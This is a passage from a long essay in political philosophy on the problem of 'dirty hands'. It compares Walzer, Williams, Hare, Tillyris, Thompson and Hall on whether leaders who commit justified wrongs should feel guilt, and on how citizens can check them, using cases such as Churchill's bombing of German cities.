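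The philosopher Stephen de Wijze (2012), in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, sides with Walzer and argues that people with dirty hands should be both punished and praised. He concedes that the usual reasons for punishment do not fit. Punishment often aims to stop the offender from repeating the act, but if the act really was necessary, we would hope he would repeat it. De Wijze instead justifies the punishment as a catharsis, as a recognition of the evil the victims suffered, and as a response to the leader's part in causing it. Nick (2022), in *Official apologies as reparations for dirty hands*, also focuses on the victims. A successor who had no part in the act can make an official apology, so the apology may help the victims without revealing anything about the conscience of the person who wronged them.

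### Tragic remorse

De Wijze also describes what the leader ought to feel, which he calls tragic remorse, a term he defended in *Tragic-Remorse* (2005). Nick (2019), in a thesis on dirty hands, explains the idea by adapting an example of Williams's to compare three drivers. The first sees another car kill a child and feels regret. The second is driving carefully when she hits and kills a child who runs out in front of her. She feels agent-regret, which is pain at having caused the death though she was not at fault. The third falls asleep at the wheel and kills a child, and feels remorse because she is to blame.

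Regret and agent-regret are not enough for the leader who ordered the torture, because he did more than witness it or cause it by accident. Ordinary remorse would wrongly suggest that he had no justification. Tragic remorse is anguish, and a sense of moral pollution, about a wrong that one committed for good moral reasons and would commit again in the same circumstances. Someone who feels it need not try to become a different sort of person, but he should try to repair the harm and should justify himself, perhaps in public.

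Tragic remorse lacks the resolution to act differently that often comes with ordinary remorse, which limits what citizens can infer from it. A leader who expresses sincere tragic remorse is telling the public that he would give the same order again. Nick still thinks this remorse helps the leader deliberate, because it keeps him committed to the value he has violated.

She also thinks it makes his behaviour understandable to other people. In one of her examples, a kidnapper tells a hostage to kill one of two fellow captives, or the kidnapper will kill all three. The hostage kills one, goes free with the other and is barely troubled by it afterwards. We might agree with the choice and still suspect that this person had not understood what it meant to take a life. Nick finds the same failing in Agamemnon, the legendary Greek commander who sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to save his expedition.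 The chorus in the play accepts that this was the better choice, but Agamemnon embraces it as though it were simply right.

In *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, de Wijze (2022) takes tragic remorse as a sign that justified wrongs really exist, although many philosophers call the idea incoherent. His example, based on a real case in Frankfurt, is a police chief who threatens to torture a kidnapper to save a child. A chief who feels tragic remorse feels compromised and dirtied, but does not hate himself as an ordinary wrongdoer might. His feeling helps to "bear witness to the evil done".

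He offers this as a tie-breaker for readers who find the theoretical arguments inconclusive, and it is too weak to be much more. Walzer's firing squad example has already shown that people can feel guilty about an act they rightly think justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls remorse "at best inconclusive" as a criterion of dirty hands. If citizens were unsure whether the police chief had wronged the kidnapper, they could infer from the chief's anguish that he thought he had, which would be useful but would not settle the question.

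The political theorist Suzanne Dovi also believes that politicians should feel guilty about their dirty hands. In a 2005 article that Nick quotes, Dovi argues that people who refuse to compromise their principles, even when the consequences are severe, "make vivid what political actors with dirty hands should feel guilty about". For example, if one minister resigns because he won't lie to the town about its hospital, the townspeople can see more clearly what the minister who stayed has given up. They can then ask whether his guilt is about that or about something easier to admit, such as the bad publicity. Nick doubts that people who refuse keep their hands clean. She thinks citizens may blame a leader who will not order the torture, because he has put their lives at risk.

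### Where Walzer and Williams part

Walzer and Williams both think that a justified act can wrong somebody, and that a decent person will go on being troubled by it. They differ mainly about what the discomfort is for. Tillyris lists Williams among the writers who hope for suffering servants, but this fits badly with Williams's remark that sackcloth does not suit politicians.

Suppose the minister's lie about the hospital stays secret forever. If his reluctance to lie made him check whether the reform really depended on the lie, it did everything Williams wanted. On Walzer's view, this is not enough, because the minister has not acknowledged his guilt to anyone, the town has no evidence about his character, and no one has reaffirmed the rule against lying.

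Suppose the lie comes out, and the minister makes a sincere and moving statement of his guilt. Walzer then has the evidence he was looking for. Williams would want to know whether the minister hesitated before lying, because if he lied easily, his sincere grief afterwards has not spared the town anything. The grief might make his future judgement more careful, but it would do so whether or not he had made the statement.

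Walzer and Williams also disagree about penance. Walzer wants a penalty, or at least wants people to imagine one, because he is asking how a guilty leader can make amends to the people he governs. Williams does not ask that question. He expects the disquiet to last because the moral loss is real, and he does not suggest that a public ritual could remove it.

Showing guilt therefore has a role in Walzer's view that it does not have in Williams's. This creates a risk, because once citizens treat guilt as evidence of good character, every politician has a reason to show some. Those who feel none have the strongest reason, since they cannot otherwise pass for the moral politician Walzer describes. Litvin (2011), in an undergraduate thesis on Walzer's proposal, asks how the public could know that a declaration of guilt was not another manoeuvre for power, given that Walzer himself thinks politicians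 have to lie. Litvin answers that even a suspect declaration can be useful if it leads citizens to examine their own moral commitments. This is a fair defence of public guilt as a civic practice, and it fits Walzer's hope that expressing guilt will reinforce moral rules, but it means giving up the claim that we can tell whom to trust by their guilt.

Williams was wary of publicity for a similar reason. He thought that demands for instant publicity, in a society that expects some morality from its politicians, had "an evident potential for hypocrisy". He saw that even a resignation is hard to interpret, because a career politician deciding whether to resign on principle is also deciding about his career, and he may find it hard to tell which of the two is motivating him.

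Guilt would be harder to fake if someone else set the penalty, which gives Walzer another reason to prefer penance to the suffering servant's private anguish. But he admits that almost nobody is in a position to set one. Without such a penalty, his test can also fail people who deserve to pass, such as a minister who cannot admit to a justified lie before it has served its purpose.

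## The view that a good leader need not suffer

Walzer and Williams both expect a decent leader to be troubled after he wrongs somebody for good reasons. Two groups of philosophers deny that he has to be. Utilitarians think that a leader who chose correctly did nothing wrong, so any guilt he feels is mistaken, though it may be useful. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire and the political theorist Tillyris, who both draw on the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, accept that the leader did wrong but think an experienced politician can know this without anguish.

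### Guilt as a useful habit

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the most careful utilitarian account of guilt in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He begins with a father who has promised his children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for a single afternoon. The father decides that he ought to show his friend round Oxford, and he feels bad about the children. Hare thinks that a man who could break his promise "without a twinge" would be morally worse than most of us. He isn't satisfied with the hard-headed view that remorse implies a wrong choice, and that the father should therefore regret the lost picnic only as he would if it had rained. Hare also discusses the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander drops depth charges on an enemy submarine knowing that they will kill shipwrecked men in the water. The commander is in anguish, and Hare says we would think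 worse of him if he were not.

Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking to explain how guilt can be appropriate when the act was right. At the critical level, a person considers all the facts of a case, imagines being in the position of everyone affected, and chooses what is best for all of them taken together. Hare argues that this gives the same answers as utilitarianism. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses could decide everything this way, but people have too little time and information, and they "cook" the results to suit themselves. For instance, they easily persuade themselves that a lie that gets them out of trouble does a lot of good and hardly any harm.

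People therefore also need an intuitive level of fairly simple principles, learned early and supported by strong feelings. They should choose these principles for the situations they are likely to meet. Hare compares this to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase them in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one every time. Similarly, it is best to bring children up to hate lying, even though a lie will occasionally be right.

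Someone brought up like this will also feel guilty on the rare occasions when lying is right. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is quite sure that he ought to lie to the border guards, but he would feel guilty doing it. He is glad that he would, and that a lie detector would pick up his guilt from his skin, because otherwise he would be "a morally worse educated man". In *Rules of war and moral reasoning* (1972), he had already defended teaching general principles and written that a man who broke one without guilt "would not be such a good man."

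Hare and Williams would therefore favour many of the same people for office, but they disagree about whether the feeling is accurate. In Williams's well-known example, a man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting another. Hare says the example shows only that decent people would conclude that they should shoot "with the greatest repugnance", and a utilitarian can agree. In his view, the repugnance shows that they were well brought up, not that the shooting would be wrong.

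### Whether the habit survives its explanation

Walzer doubts that anyone who believed this account would keep feeling guilty. Suppose a philosopher tells a minister who feels guilty that he has done nothing wrong, but that it is useful for ministers to feel as though they have. Either the minister rejects the explanation, which Walzer thinks is probably the best outcome for a utilitarian, or he accepts it and stops feeling guilty. Walzer allows that some people might go on feeling a "superstitious anxiety" about acts they believe are innocent. But the more fully a politician accepts the utilitarian account, the less guilt he is likely to feel, so it is not useful for politicians to believe it. Walzer also points out that utilitarians who encourage this guilt are encouraging innocent people to suffer.

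Hare's Berlin example partly answers Walzer, since Hare knows where his guilt comes from and still expects to feel it. Similarly, people who understand why a fear of heights is useful still feel it on a glass floor. But that fear can fade as people get used to glass floors, and a minister who regarded his guilt as a leftover from childhood would have some reason to let it fade too.

Utilitarians have a better answer in Hare's warning that people distort their calculations to suit themselves. A minister may be sure he must lie, but know that he would feel just as sure if he were deceiving himself. He then has a reason to treat his unease as a warning and check again, even if he believes that a justified lie wrongs nobody. A utilitarian's reluctance is therefore less fragile than Williams's argument implies, at least until the minister acts. Once the minister has checked carefully and told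 the lie, a utilitarian has less reason to want the unease to last. He can say that it keeps the habit of reluctance strong for next time, and that the habit would not protect anyone if a minister could switch it off whenever he felt sure.

Williams doubts that people can keep such habits on these terms. He argues that utilitarians treat practical thinking as if it took up no "psychological room", when people who think differently about what to do are different kinds of people. He contrasts the utilitarian minister with a lapsed Catholic who still feels guilty about missing Mass. The Catholic wants to be rid of his guilt for good, but the minister has to stand by his hatred of lying in general while discounting it in the present case. Williams sees no reason to think that most of the dispositions we value could stay strong while giving way whenever a calculation required it.

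He makes a partial exception for feelings about keeping promises and telling the truth, which experience can shape to fit utilitarian thinking. This is a large concession for politicians, because most of their everyday wrongdoing consists of lies and broken promises. Hare's account is harder to believe about torture, because a man who could put aside his revulsion whenever he calculated that torture would do more good than harm probably did not feel much revulsion to begin with.

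Williams's deeper objection is that the utilitarian leaves out moral cost. The utilitarian can reply that he has left out nothing, because when the minister considered lying, he imagined himself as one of the townspeople and gave full weight to their health, their anger and their future trust in government. Hare can also explain why the minister still thinks he should not have lied, since a person can make an exception to a principle and keep believing in it. But this explains the minister's state of mind, and Williams is concerned with the town's complaint. A resident who learns that the minister weighed her interests and found them outweighed can still say that he owed her the truth. Whether people think Hare has missed something will depend on whether they find her complaint fair or think she is only disappointed.

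This disagreement matters less for choosing leaders than for moral theory. Hare does not recommend leaders who feel nothing. He thinks only his archangel could safely do without moral feelings, and he warns that people who trust themselves to think like archangels may become fallen ones. His account mainly undermines Walzer's further demand that a leader who acted rightly should *believe* himself guilty.

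### Politics as a way of life

Tillyris more directly attacks the idea that good leaders suffer. He calls it the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, a name he takes from the political theorist Derek Edyvane. It holds that good politicians anguish over their dilemmas and repent of the wrongs they do, and that we should be wary of any who don't. Tillyris attributes it to nearly everyone who writes about dirty hands, including Walzer and Williams.

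Tillyris thinks the hypothesis makes good government unstable. If politics regularly requires people to do wrong, and decent people suffer each time, they can easily end their suffering by growing indifferent or by leaving. Those who grow indifferent may also lose sight of the line between necessary wrongs and ordinary sleaze. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory whether repeated wrongdoing makes people indifferent. Others leave, as Tim Farron did when he resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he had been "torn between living as a faithful Christian and serving as a political leader". If Tillyris is right, a public that insists on anguished leaders may lose the decent ones and keep those who have stopped caring.

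In *'Learning how not to be good'* (2015), Tillyris traces the mistake to philosophers' habit of studying one terrible decision at a time. Walzer's politician orders a single act of torture to find hidden bombs and then has to live with it. But the philosopher Henry Shue points out that torture takes skill and experience. For the order to work, somebody must already have trained torturers and kept them secret, so the politician or somebody else had dirty hands long before the bombs were planted. Politics is a career, and a person shattered by each such decision could not do the job for long. Tillyris quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought the image of the anguished politician appealed to intellectuals and called it a fantasy.

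His alternative comes from Berlin's reading of Machiavelli, in which politics and private morality are two complete ways of life, each with its own virtues. A person may choose to live like a monk, but he must not then make himself responsible for other people's lives. Someone who chooses politics has accepted its methods and, Berlin writes, does "not look back". On this reading, the people who agonize are those who thought they could live both lives at once.

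Hampshire similarly contrasts the innocent person, whose virtues include purity and absolute integrity, with the experienced person, whose virtues include tenacity, courage and intelligence. Experience brings what he calls "guilty knowledge", the expectation that one will usually have to choose the lesser of two evils and that the results will be mixed at best. Guilty knowledge is not a feeling of guilt. An experienced politician knows what is bad about his choice but remains clear-headed and undivided about his duty. Hampshire adds that such people find political skill and intrigue exciting.

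Tillyris's literary example is Hoederer, the party leader in Sartre's *Dirty Hands*. When Hugo, a young idealist, says that he never lies to his comrades, Hoederer replies that he himself will lie when he must, and that purity is an idea for a yogi or a monk. He admits that his hands are filthy, but he isn't tormented by it. Tillyris points out that Hugo isn't afraid of bloodshed, though philosophers who borrow the play's title often take him for a squeamish man facing a ruthless one. Hugo cannot stand Hoederer's plan to compromise with the party's rivals because he thinks it would contaminate the cause. Hoederer accuses him of loving principles rather than people, and of wanting to blow the world up rather than change it.

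Tillyris uses the play to show that a man with a tender conscience can be more dangerous than one who is at peace with dirty hands. The warning is fair, because reluctance protects people only if it is a reluctance to hurt them. Hugo's scruples are about the party's purity and would not have protected its enemies. But Williams would not have chosen Hugo either, since he wanted politicians to be reluctant for the sake of the people they wrong. Hoederer is fictional, so he can show that a calm and responsible politician is imaginable, but not that such people are common.

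### Whether inner conflict has to hurt

A critic may say that if Hoederer really feels the pull of both politics and morality, he must be suffering in secret or confused about his situation. Tillyris replies that the critic is assuming inner conflict hurts. He thinks people believe this because they regard conflict as a kind of malfunction. A damaged body usually hurts, so they expect a divided mind to hurt too.

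He traces this picture to Plato, who taught that a healthy soul is unified. Hampshire argued that Plato shaped his picture of the soul to match his ideal city, in which he wanted no conflict either. A democrat could just as well describe the soul as an assembly of competing desires in which the strongest coalition wins. Nobody can look inside a soul to check which picture is correct. Hampshire preferred the view of the Greek philosopher Heraclitus that conflict is normal and gives life its energy. Every way of life shuts out others worth living, so anybody who chooses one can expect to feel some pull from the rest.

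Philosophers might answer that they find moral conflict painful themselves. Tillyris cites Edyvane's reply that this reasoning is circular because people infer from the pain that conflict is a malfunction, then take the malfunction as proof that the pain is appropriate. Hampshire adds that theorists are very different from rulers, so a theorist's discomfort is a poor guide to what a ruler must feel.

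Tillyris shows that a person can be conflicted without being in pain. But his diagnosis doesn't fit Williams well, though Hampshire, reviewing the book that contains Williams's essay on politicians, complained that Williams was still too much under Plato's influence. Williams says the minister should be uneasy because he has wronged a town, not because his soul is out of order. Similarly, we can think that a person in painful grief has something to grieve about without thinking that he is malfunctioning. A defender of Williams can accept everything Tillyris says about the soul and still ask whether a leader who feels no disquiet will notice when an act stops being necessary.

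### Churchill and the bombing of German cities

Tillyris's main historical example is Winston Churchill, Britain's prime minister for most of the Second World War. He argues that Churchill knew the moral harm in his decisions but neither anguished over it nor repented. In 1940, Churchill told his colleague Lord Beaverbrook that the only sure way to defeat Hitler was an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. He also wrote of "the inward excitement which comes from a prolonged balancing of terrible things". When the boys of Harrow School sang a verse in his honour in 1941, he asked them to change its "darker days" to "sterner days", because he thought these were great days to be alive.

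Williams's claim about reluctance implies that a leader untroubled by bombing cities would probably keep bombing them after the need had passed.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that this is what Britain did, although he wasn't testing Williams's claim, which appeared a year later. He defines a supreme emergency as a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and he believes Britain faced one from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. They could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the crews that reached their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so cities were the only practical targets. By early 1942, crews had orders to aim at built-up areas rather than at docks or factories, and planners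 were picking out working-class districts.

Neither part of this justification lasted. Navigation improved quickly, and the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war. In July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Britain had planned to "shatter Germany by bombing" when it was fighting alone, but that its allies' strength had now "rendered other possibilities open." He still said it would be a mistake to abandon the original idea, and called for severe bombing on an ever-increasing scale. According to Walzer, most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after this.

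The argument for the raids also changed. In 1940, Churchill called bombers the only "means of victory". Later, Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from 1942, argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. As the bombing grew, the case for it shifted from what victory required to what would merely hasten it, the same shift that Williams's politicians make.

The public did not clearly force Churchill to continue. He claimed that Londoners would vote overwhelmingly to repay the Germans in full. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of people in rural northern areas that had hardly been bombed wanted reprisal raids, compared with only 45 per cent in central London.

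Churchill did raise a doubt near the end of the war, after seeing accounts of the February 1945 raid on Dresden, according to his biographer Martin Gilbert (cited in International Churchill Society, 2015). On 28 March, in a minute to General Ismay, his chief military assistant, he wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He asked for more precise attacks on military targets instead of "mere acts of terror and wanton destruction, however impressive." Even here he gave a practical reason, that the Allies would otherwise take over "an utterly ruined land."

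His commanders objected to the minute, and the same day Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, wrote in his own minute that Churchill had agreed to withdraw it and write another that dealt only with the Allies' interests. In the new version, dated 1 April, Churchill asked whether the attacks might "do more harm to ourselves in the long run" than to the German war effort. Portal's deputy, Norman Bottomley, told Harris that Churchill had withdrawn the words about terror and wanton destruction.

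Churchill could evidently see the bombing as terror and suspect that the official reasons for it were pretexts. But he wrote this nearly three years after the justification had, in Walzer's view, run out, and he dropped the moral language as soon as his colleagues objected. Like the groups Williams worried about, those colleagues evidently found it easier to discuss the cost of rebuilding Germany than to discuss terror.

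The case fits Williams's prediction but is weak evidence for it. Historians dispute whether the later raids were unnecessary. Some accept Harris's view that the raids shortened the war, while others think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. If the raids were still necessary in 1944, Churchill did not carry on too long. Historians also ask whether British leaders in 1940 saw themselves as facing the kind of emergency that Walzer describes. A large bombing force is also hard to stop once a country has built it, and Walzer remarks that Harris's memoirs sometimes read like those of a bureaucrat defending his office. An anguished prime minister might have given the same orders as Churchill.

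Churchill may also have lacked the calm awareness that Tillyris admires. In a footnote, Tillyris quotes the scholar Alex Bellamy, who found no evidence that Churchill had moral concerns about terror bombing when the campaign began. Bellamy says Churchill distanced himself from the bombing only when it was no longer useful and the public plainly disliked it. If Bellamy is right, Churchill showed the indifference that Tillyris fears, and we can learn little from his case about politicians who understand what they are doing and stay calm.

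Walzer's complaint about the aftermath also supports this view. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong. Unlike other well-known commanders, Harris did not receive a peerage, and he felt that the government had made him a scapegoat. *Return from the Wilderness*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, attributes this partly to Harris's own "cussed stoicism and lack of political intuition". Walzer wishes that Churchill had praised the crews' courage, explained the wrong the country had done to survive, and said that nobody could take pride in what the crews had done. A leader could say this without anguish, as long as he had Hampshire's guilty knowledge and was willing to admit it.

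### What calm awareness would have to do

Williams wanted disquiet to make a leader check before he acts, and to keep the question open afterwards. Calm awareness could serve the first purpose fairly well. A surgeon with steady hands may examine the case for an operation more carefully than a frightened one, and a minister who calmly lists the people his lie will wrong may judge the lie better than one who is desperate for the meeting to end.

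The second job is harder. In July 1942, Churchill stated the facts that had removed the original reason for the bombing, and then called for more of it. Knowing these facts was not enough, because nothing made him treat them as a reason to stop. Disquiet might have done so, since a man who hates what he is doing will look for the day when he no longer has to. Someone at peace with it needs another way to notice that day, such as deciding at the start which events would end the bombing, and then keeping to that decision.

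Tillyris's account doesn't rule this out, and a calm leader who did it reliably would be an exception to Williams's claim. But Tillyris also defends politicians who enjoy the dirty side of politics, and they are harder to trust because a leader who finds it exciting to balance terrible things has a motive to continue. An anguished leader has a motive to stop, and a calm one has no motive either way.

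## The view that checks matter more than conscience

Walzer, Williams and their critics all ask what a leader who wrongs people for good reasons should think and feel. Shklar (1982), in *Putting Cruelty First*, asked instead whether the leader really had to wrong them. She and like-minded writers think citizens protect themselves better by testing leaders' claims and limiting their power than by looking for leaders with sensitive consciences.

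### Whether the act was necessary

Governments usually excuse their worst acts by saying they had no choice. Shklar doubted this excuse, and found support in the French writers Michel de Montaigne and Montesquieu, who had spent years as magistrates in Bordeaux in the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries respectively. Both accepted that states sometimes have to respond to danger, but thought much of what rulers called necessity was "merely princely wilfulness". They distrusted every ruling class, including their own, and wanted judges to have as little discretion as possible.

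Shklar thinks that followers of Machiavelli mean more than responding to a danger when they speak of necessity. They are confident that a clever ruler who has analysed events can control them, an attitude she calls "the utopianism of efficiency". Montaigne thought politics was too chaotic to be controlled in this way. For example, a minister who says he must lie to a town about its hospital is predicting that the truth would cause an outcry, that the outcry would sink his reform, and that nobody could revive the reform later. If he has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each step, given that he was right about the ones before, he has only about an even chance of being right about all three.

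Montaigne asked that princes who must commit atrocities at least regret them, which sounds like Walzer's view. Shklar says this "amounts to throwing up one's hands in despair". On her reading, people ask a prince for regret once they have given up hope of stopping him, and she preferred to stop him. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* quotes her warning against "every extra-legal, secret, and unauthorized act by public agents or their deputies", and describes her aim as putting the state on the defensive whenever it punishes anyone.

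### Holding leaders to account afterwards

Citizens often learn about secret acts too late to prevent them, and Thompson (2018), in *Political Ethics*, considers what they can do afterwards. He objects that Walzer and his philosophical critics concentrate on how to discipline the guilty leader, as though the leader had acted alone. In a democracy, a leader acts in the citizens' name and with their implicit approval. Citizens therefore need ways to hold the leader to account for decisions he was entitled to make in secret, and they and the state must decide what they owe his victims. If the leader had no democratic authority for the decision, Thompson says, they should treat it as an abuse of power rather than a moral dilemma.

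De Wijze, in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), quotes Thompson's earlier argument that a leader is not uniquely guilty of a wrong if citizens consent to it. If he acts without their consent, he also wrongs the democratic process and makes it harder for anyone to judge whether the original wrong was justified. For example, a minister who lies about a hospital reform also deprives the town of the facts it needs to decide whether the reform justified the lie.

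Thompson (2010), in *Constitutional Character*, still allows some deception, on four conditions. It must serve a widely accepted goal, and there must be no reasonable alternative, such as declining to comment. It must be an isolated act. And unless it is a kind the public could approve in advance, such as a police sting, officials must make sure that others can review it later. His example is President Kennedy, who told reporters in November 1962 that his negotiations with the Soviet Union had dealt only with its missiles in Cuba, although he had privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Thompson thinks this lie may have met every condition except review. Kennedy's advisers did not report the promise publicly until 1972, when voters could no longer penalise anyone for the lie or change how officials handled the next crisis.

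A leader can meet the condition about review regardless of how he feels. He can be untroubled by a lie and still put an honest account of it in the archive, and even severe guilt might not stop him from burning the papers.

Thompson also shows how a public admission can hinder accountability. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, Kennedy privately blamed the CIA, the military chiefs and nearly everyone else who had known of the plan. In public he claimed "sole responsibility" and objected when people tried to blame others. Thompson argues that this cut short any inquiry into those officials, and any debate about whether the United States should have been subverting a foreign government at all. In April 1973, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon said that it would be cowardly to blame his subordinates and accepted the responsibility himself. Thompson suspects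 that the guiltiest officials are the most insistent on taking responsibility. He wants leaders who do so to dismiss senior people, allow independent investigations and change the institutions that failed. Walzer also wanted leaders to accept some penalty, which these presidents did not do when they claimed responsibility.

Accountability also has to cover what leaders did before the emergency. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) describes Thompson's treatment of Abe Beame, who was mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Thompson does not blame Beame for the steps he had to take as mayor to control the crisis. But Beame had earlier been budget director and then controller, so he carried much of the blame for the accounting practices that led to it. If citizens look only at the moment of decision, they will miss that a leader may be partly responsible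 for creating a real necessity.

### Who the theory is for

Hall goes further than Thompson and suggests that people who want responsible politics should largely stop thinking in terms of dirty hands. He starts with a question Williams raised in a later essay about who a work of political philosophy is for. Williams distinguished a work's listener, the person it appears to address, from its audience, the people the writer expects to learn from it. *The Prince*, for example, addresses a prince, but Machiavelli wrote it for a much wider public. Hall asks who is supposed to learn from Walzer's story about the leader who orders torture to find hidden bombs. He thinks the lesson is bad for both possible audiences, leaders and citizens.

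If security officials ask a leader to authorise the torture of a prisoner, they will tell him that this time it really is necessary, "as it always is", Hall adds. A responsible leader will know that other leaders have been told the same thing, mostly by people who were wrong. He will also know that Walzer's story leaves out the usual difficulties, which are that officials can only suspect they have the right prisoner and that torture produces a great deal of false information. The story has nevertheless spread beyond philosophy. According to Hall, the former British prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May invoked it when discussing torture and degrading treatment before a parliamentary committee.

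A responsible leader also has reason to distrust himself. Hall takes this point from Weber, whose suffering politician Walzer admired. Weber called vanity the "mortal enemy" of good political conduct, because power gives people the thrilling sense that they are shaping history. A leader who saves a city by making a terrible decision can expect glory for it, so he is badly placed to judge whether the decision was necessary. Hall thinks such a leader should therefore be very reluctant to bypass the public institutions that exist to correct individuals' bad judgement.

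Hall argues that the theory of dirty hands makes this vanity worse by casting leaders as martyrs who "choose to ruin themselves for the rest of us", and he calls the theory seductive for this reason. An ambitious man who reads Walzer can learn to see an act of cruelty as a sacrifice of his own innocence, and the worse he feels, the nobler the sacrifice will seem to him. In seeing it this way, he hardly considers the prisoner, who has lost more than he has.

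Hall quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers generally see themselves as "guardians of the common good" who "endure perhaps some sleepless nights" for the sake of an ignorant majority. Unless most torture was necessary, most of them were wrong about their duty, and neither their good intentions nor their sleepless nights corrected the mistake.

Dorfman's remark weakens Walzer's position more than Williams's, because Walzer treated a leader's suffering as evidence of good character, while Williams never claimed that reluctant people always stop. Dorfman was also describing people who went through with torture. The remark leaves out anyone who found torture too hateful to carry out, so we can't infer from it how many people discomfort has held back.

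The theory is no better suited to citizens. Hall thinks they should assume that officials will abuse power if they can, without becoming so cynical that they expect nothing good from politics. They should also be suspicious of a theory that encourages the public to be less morally demanding, because politicians benefit when that happens. Hall rejects the possible defence that the theory at least helps citizens judge afterwards whether a wrong was justified. They would need to know what the leader knew, and hardly any existing democracies, if any, are open enough for them to find out. Citizens don't need the theory to conclude that governments should be more open.

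This is also a problem for Thompson, because nobody can review a decision without seeing the evidence for it. But a court or committee with access to secret papers can see much that the public cannot. Citizens' ignorance gives them good reason to doubt their own verdict on a particular act of torture, and equally good reason to want such bodies to exist and have real powers.

Hall limits his argument to grave violence and takes no position on the lesser wrongs that mostly concerned Williams. The limit is sensible, since a minister who demanded overwhelming proof before giving any evasive answer could hardly negotiate a budget. Hall also accepts that a real emergency may occur, which raises the question of who should then decide. S. L. Sutherland, whose view de Wijze discusses, argues that public procedures should replace one person's judgement, which is unreliable, especially when he has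 to decide quickly and with little information. De Wijze replies that public deliberation is often impossible in such conditions. Haste therefore makes checks both harder to apply and more necessary. A government can partly solve this problem by setting rules in advance, as it does for police deception, but only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

### Doubt and disquiet

Hall and Williams both want a leader who resists when advisers tell him to do something terrible. Hall's leader resists because he doubts that the act is necessary, whereas Williams's leader is disquieted by the act itself and would be even if he were certain it was necessary. Hall himself draws this contrast. He grants that a responsible leader will be reluctant because a justified wrong leaves a moral remainder, but he thinks it matters more that such a leader will hardly ever believe the justification.

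Doubt is more useful than disquiet because it concerns whether the act is necessary. Disquiet comes either way, so it can only prompt leaders to check. Invented figures show how carefully they should check. Suppose advisers tell leaders 1,000 times that some grave wrong is necessary, and are right 50 times. Their case looks convincing in 40 of those 50 instances and in 190 of the other 950. Leaders who act whenever they are convinced will act 230 times, but only 40 of those acts, about 17 per cent, will be necessary. This can happen even if they weigh every case honestly, because false claims are so much more common than true ones.

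Suppose that he must also persuade reviewers who can examine the evidence themselves, and that they approve 36 of the 40 necessary acts and 19 of the 190 unnecessary ones. About 65 per cent of the acts that go ahead are then necessary. The review prevents 171 grave wrongs but blocks four necessary acts. If the reviewers see only the advisers' summary, however, the same cases will probably convince them too, and the review will achieve very little.

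A leader can talk himself out of doubt. If vanity distorts his judgement about whether to act, as Hall says, it will also distort his judgement about whether he has doubted enough. A man who would enjoy the glory of saving the city will tend to find the evidence sufficient. One who hates the thought of torture wants the evidence to be weak, so he will look for flaws in it, and he is more likely to call in the reviewers even when nobody can make him.

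Doubt also ends once the leader is convinced. If he correctly decides that an act is necessary, Hall's kind of resistance, unlike Williams's, gives him no further reason to compensate the victim or to notice when the emergency is over.

When an independent body can examine a claim of necessity before anyone acts on it, doubt probably guards against error better than disquiet does, because other people can share and test it. Disquiet matters more when a leader must decide in secret or in a hurry, since he may then be the only person who can object.

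### Which people a system selects

Williams did not rely on leaders' characters alone either. In his essay on politicians, before the closing discussion of violence, he asks what sort of system we want, what dispositions we want in the people who act within it, and whether the system favours people with those dispositions. He notes that the English legal system needs fair-minded judges but recruits them mainly from advocates, who make their names by arguing for one side. Politics may have a worse problem, since many people believe that it selects for cynicism and perhaps for brutality. Williams briefly describes four dimensions of a political system that affect which dispositions it favours.

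Williams thought public scrutiny of politicians had mixed effects, although many people, particularly in the United States, assume it makes them more honest. In his view, it encourages hypocrisy and, because the media show each act so crudely, leads politicians to compete to get their own version out first. In *Secret Government*, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann similarly argues that legislators deliberate better behind closed doors, provided that somebody outside can hold them to account and the system selects the participants in the right way. Such secrecy is compatible with Thompson's demand for review, because the review can come later. A minister who knows that investigators will read the minutes in five years has a reason to behave well without needing to perform for the next day's newspapers.

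Relations among politicians can also act as a check. People often say that politicians should not form a closed circle with its own understandings, and Williams agrees that a ruthless clique is worse when less ruthless outsiders cannot check it. But sometimes the clique is less ruthless than the outsiders. If a newcomer proposes prosecuting his opponents on invented charges, the established politicians may refuse to discuss it because such things are not done, and breaking up their circle would remove that check.

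Recruitment also matters. Williams said that political systems with disputed or irregular succession notoriously select for ruthless people. Where no accepted procedure decides who rules next, people willing to fight for power will usually beat those who are not. He thought this was hard to change, but a good reason to prefer some systems to others.

The remaining dimension is promotion. Reaching the top usually takes ambition and a kind of professionalism that do not always go with good judgement. Williams wanted systems not to demand these qualities too early, so that people without the "elbow-power" for the highest office could have honourable careers just below it. When the British politician R. A. Butler retired, after holding almost every major office except prime minister, some people suggested his career had been a failure. Where people think like that, an able politician who dislikes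 trampling on rivals must either learn to do it or accept looking like a failure.

Williams calls these points hints and offers almost no evidence for them. They are still useful to anyone who wants reluctant leaders, because voters can use them without knowing a candidate's motives. Voters can ask whether their system drives reluctant people out long before an election.

### People to apply the rules

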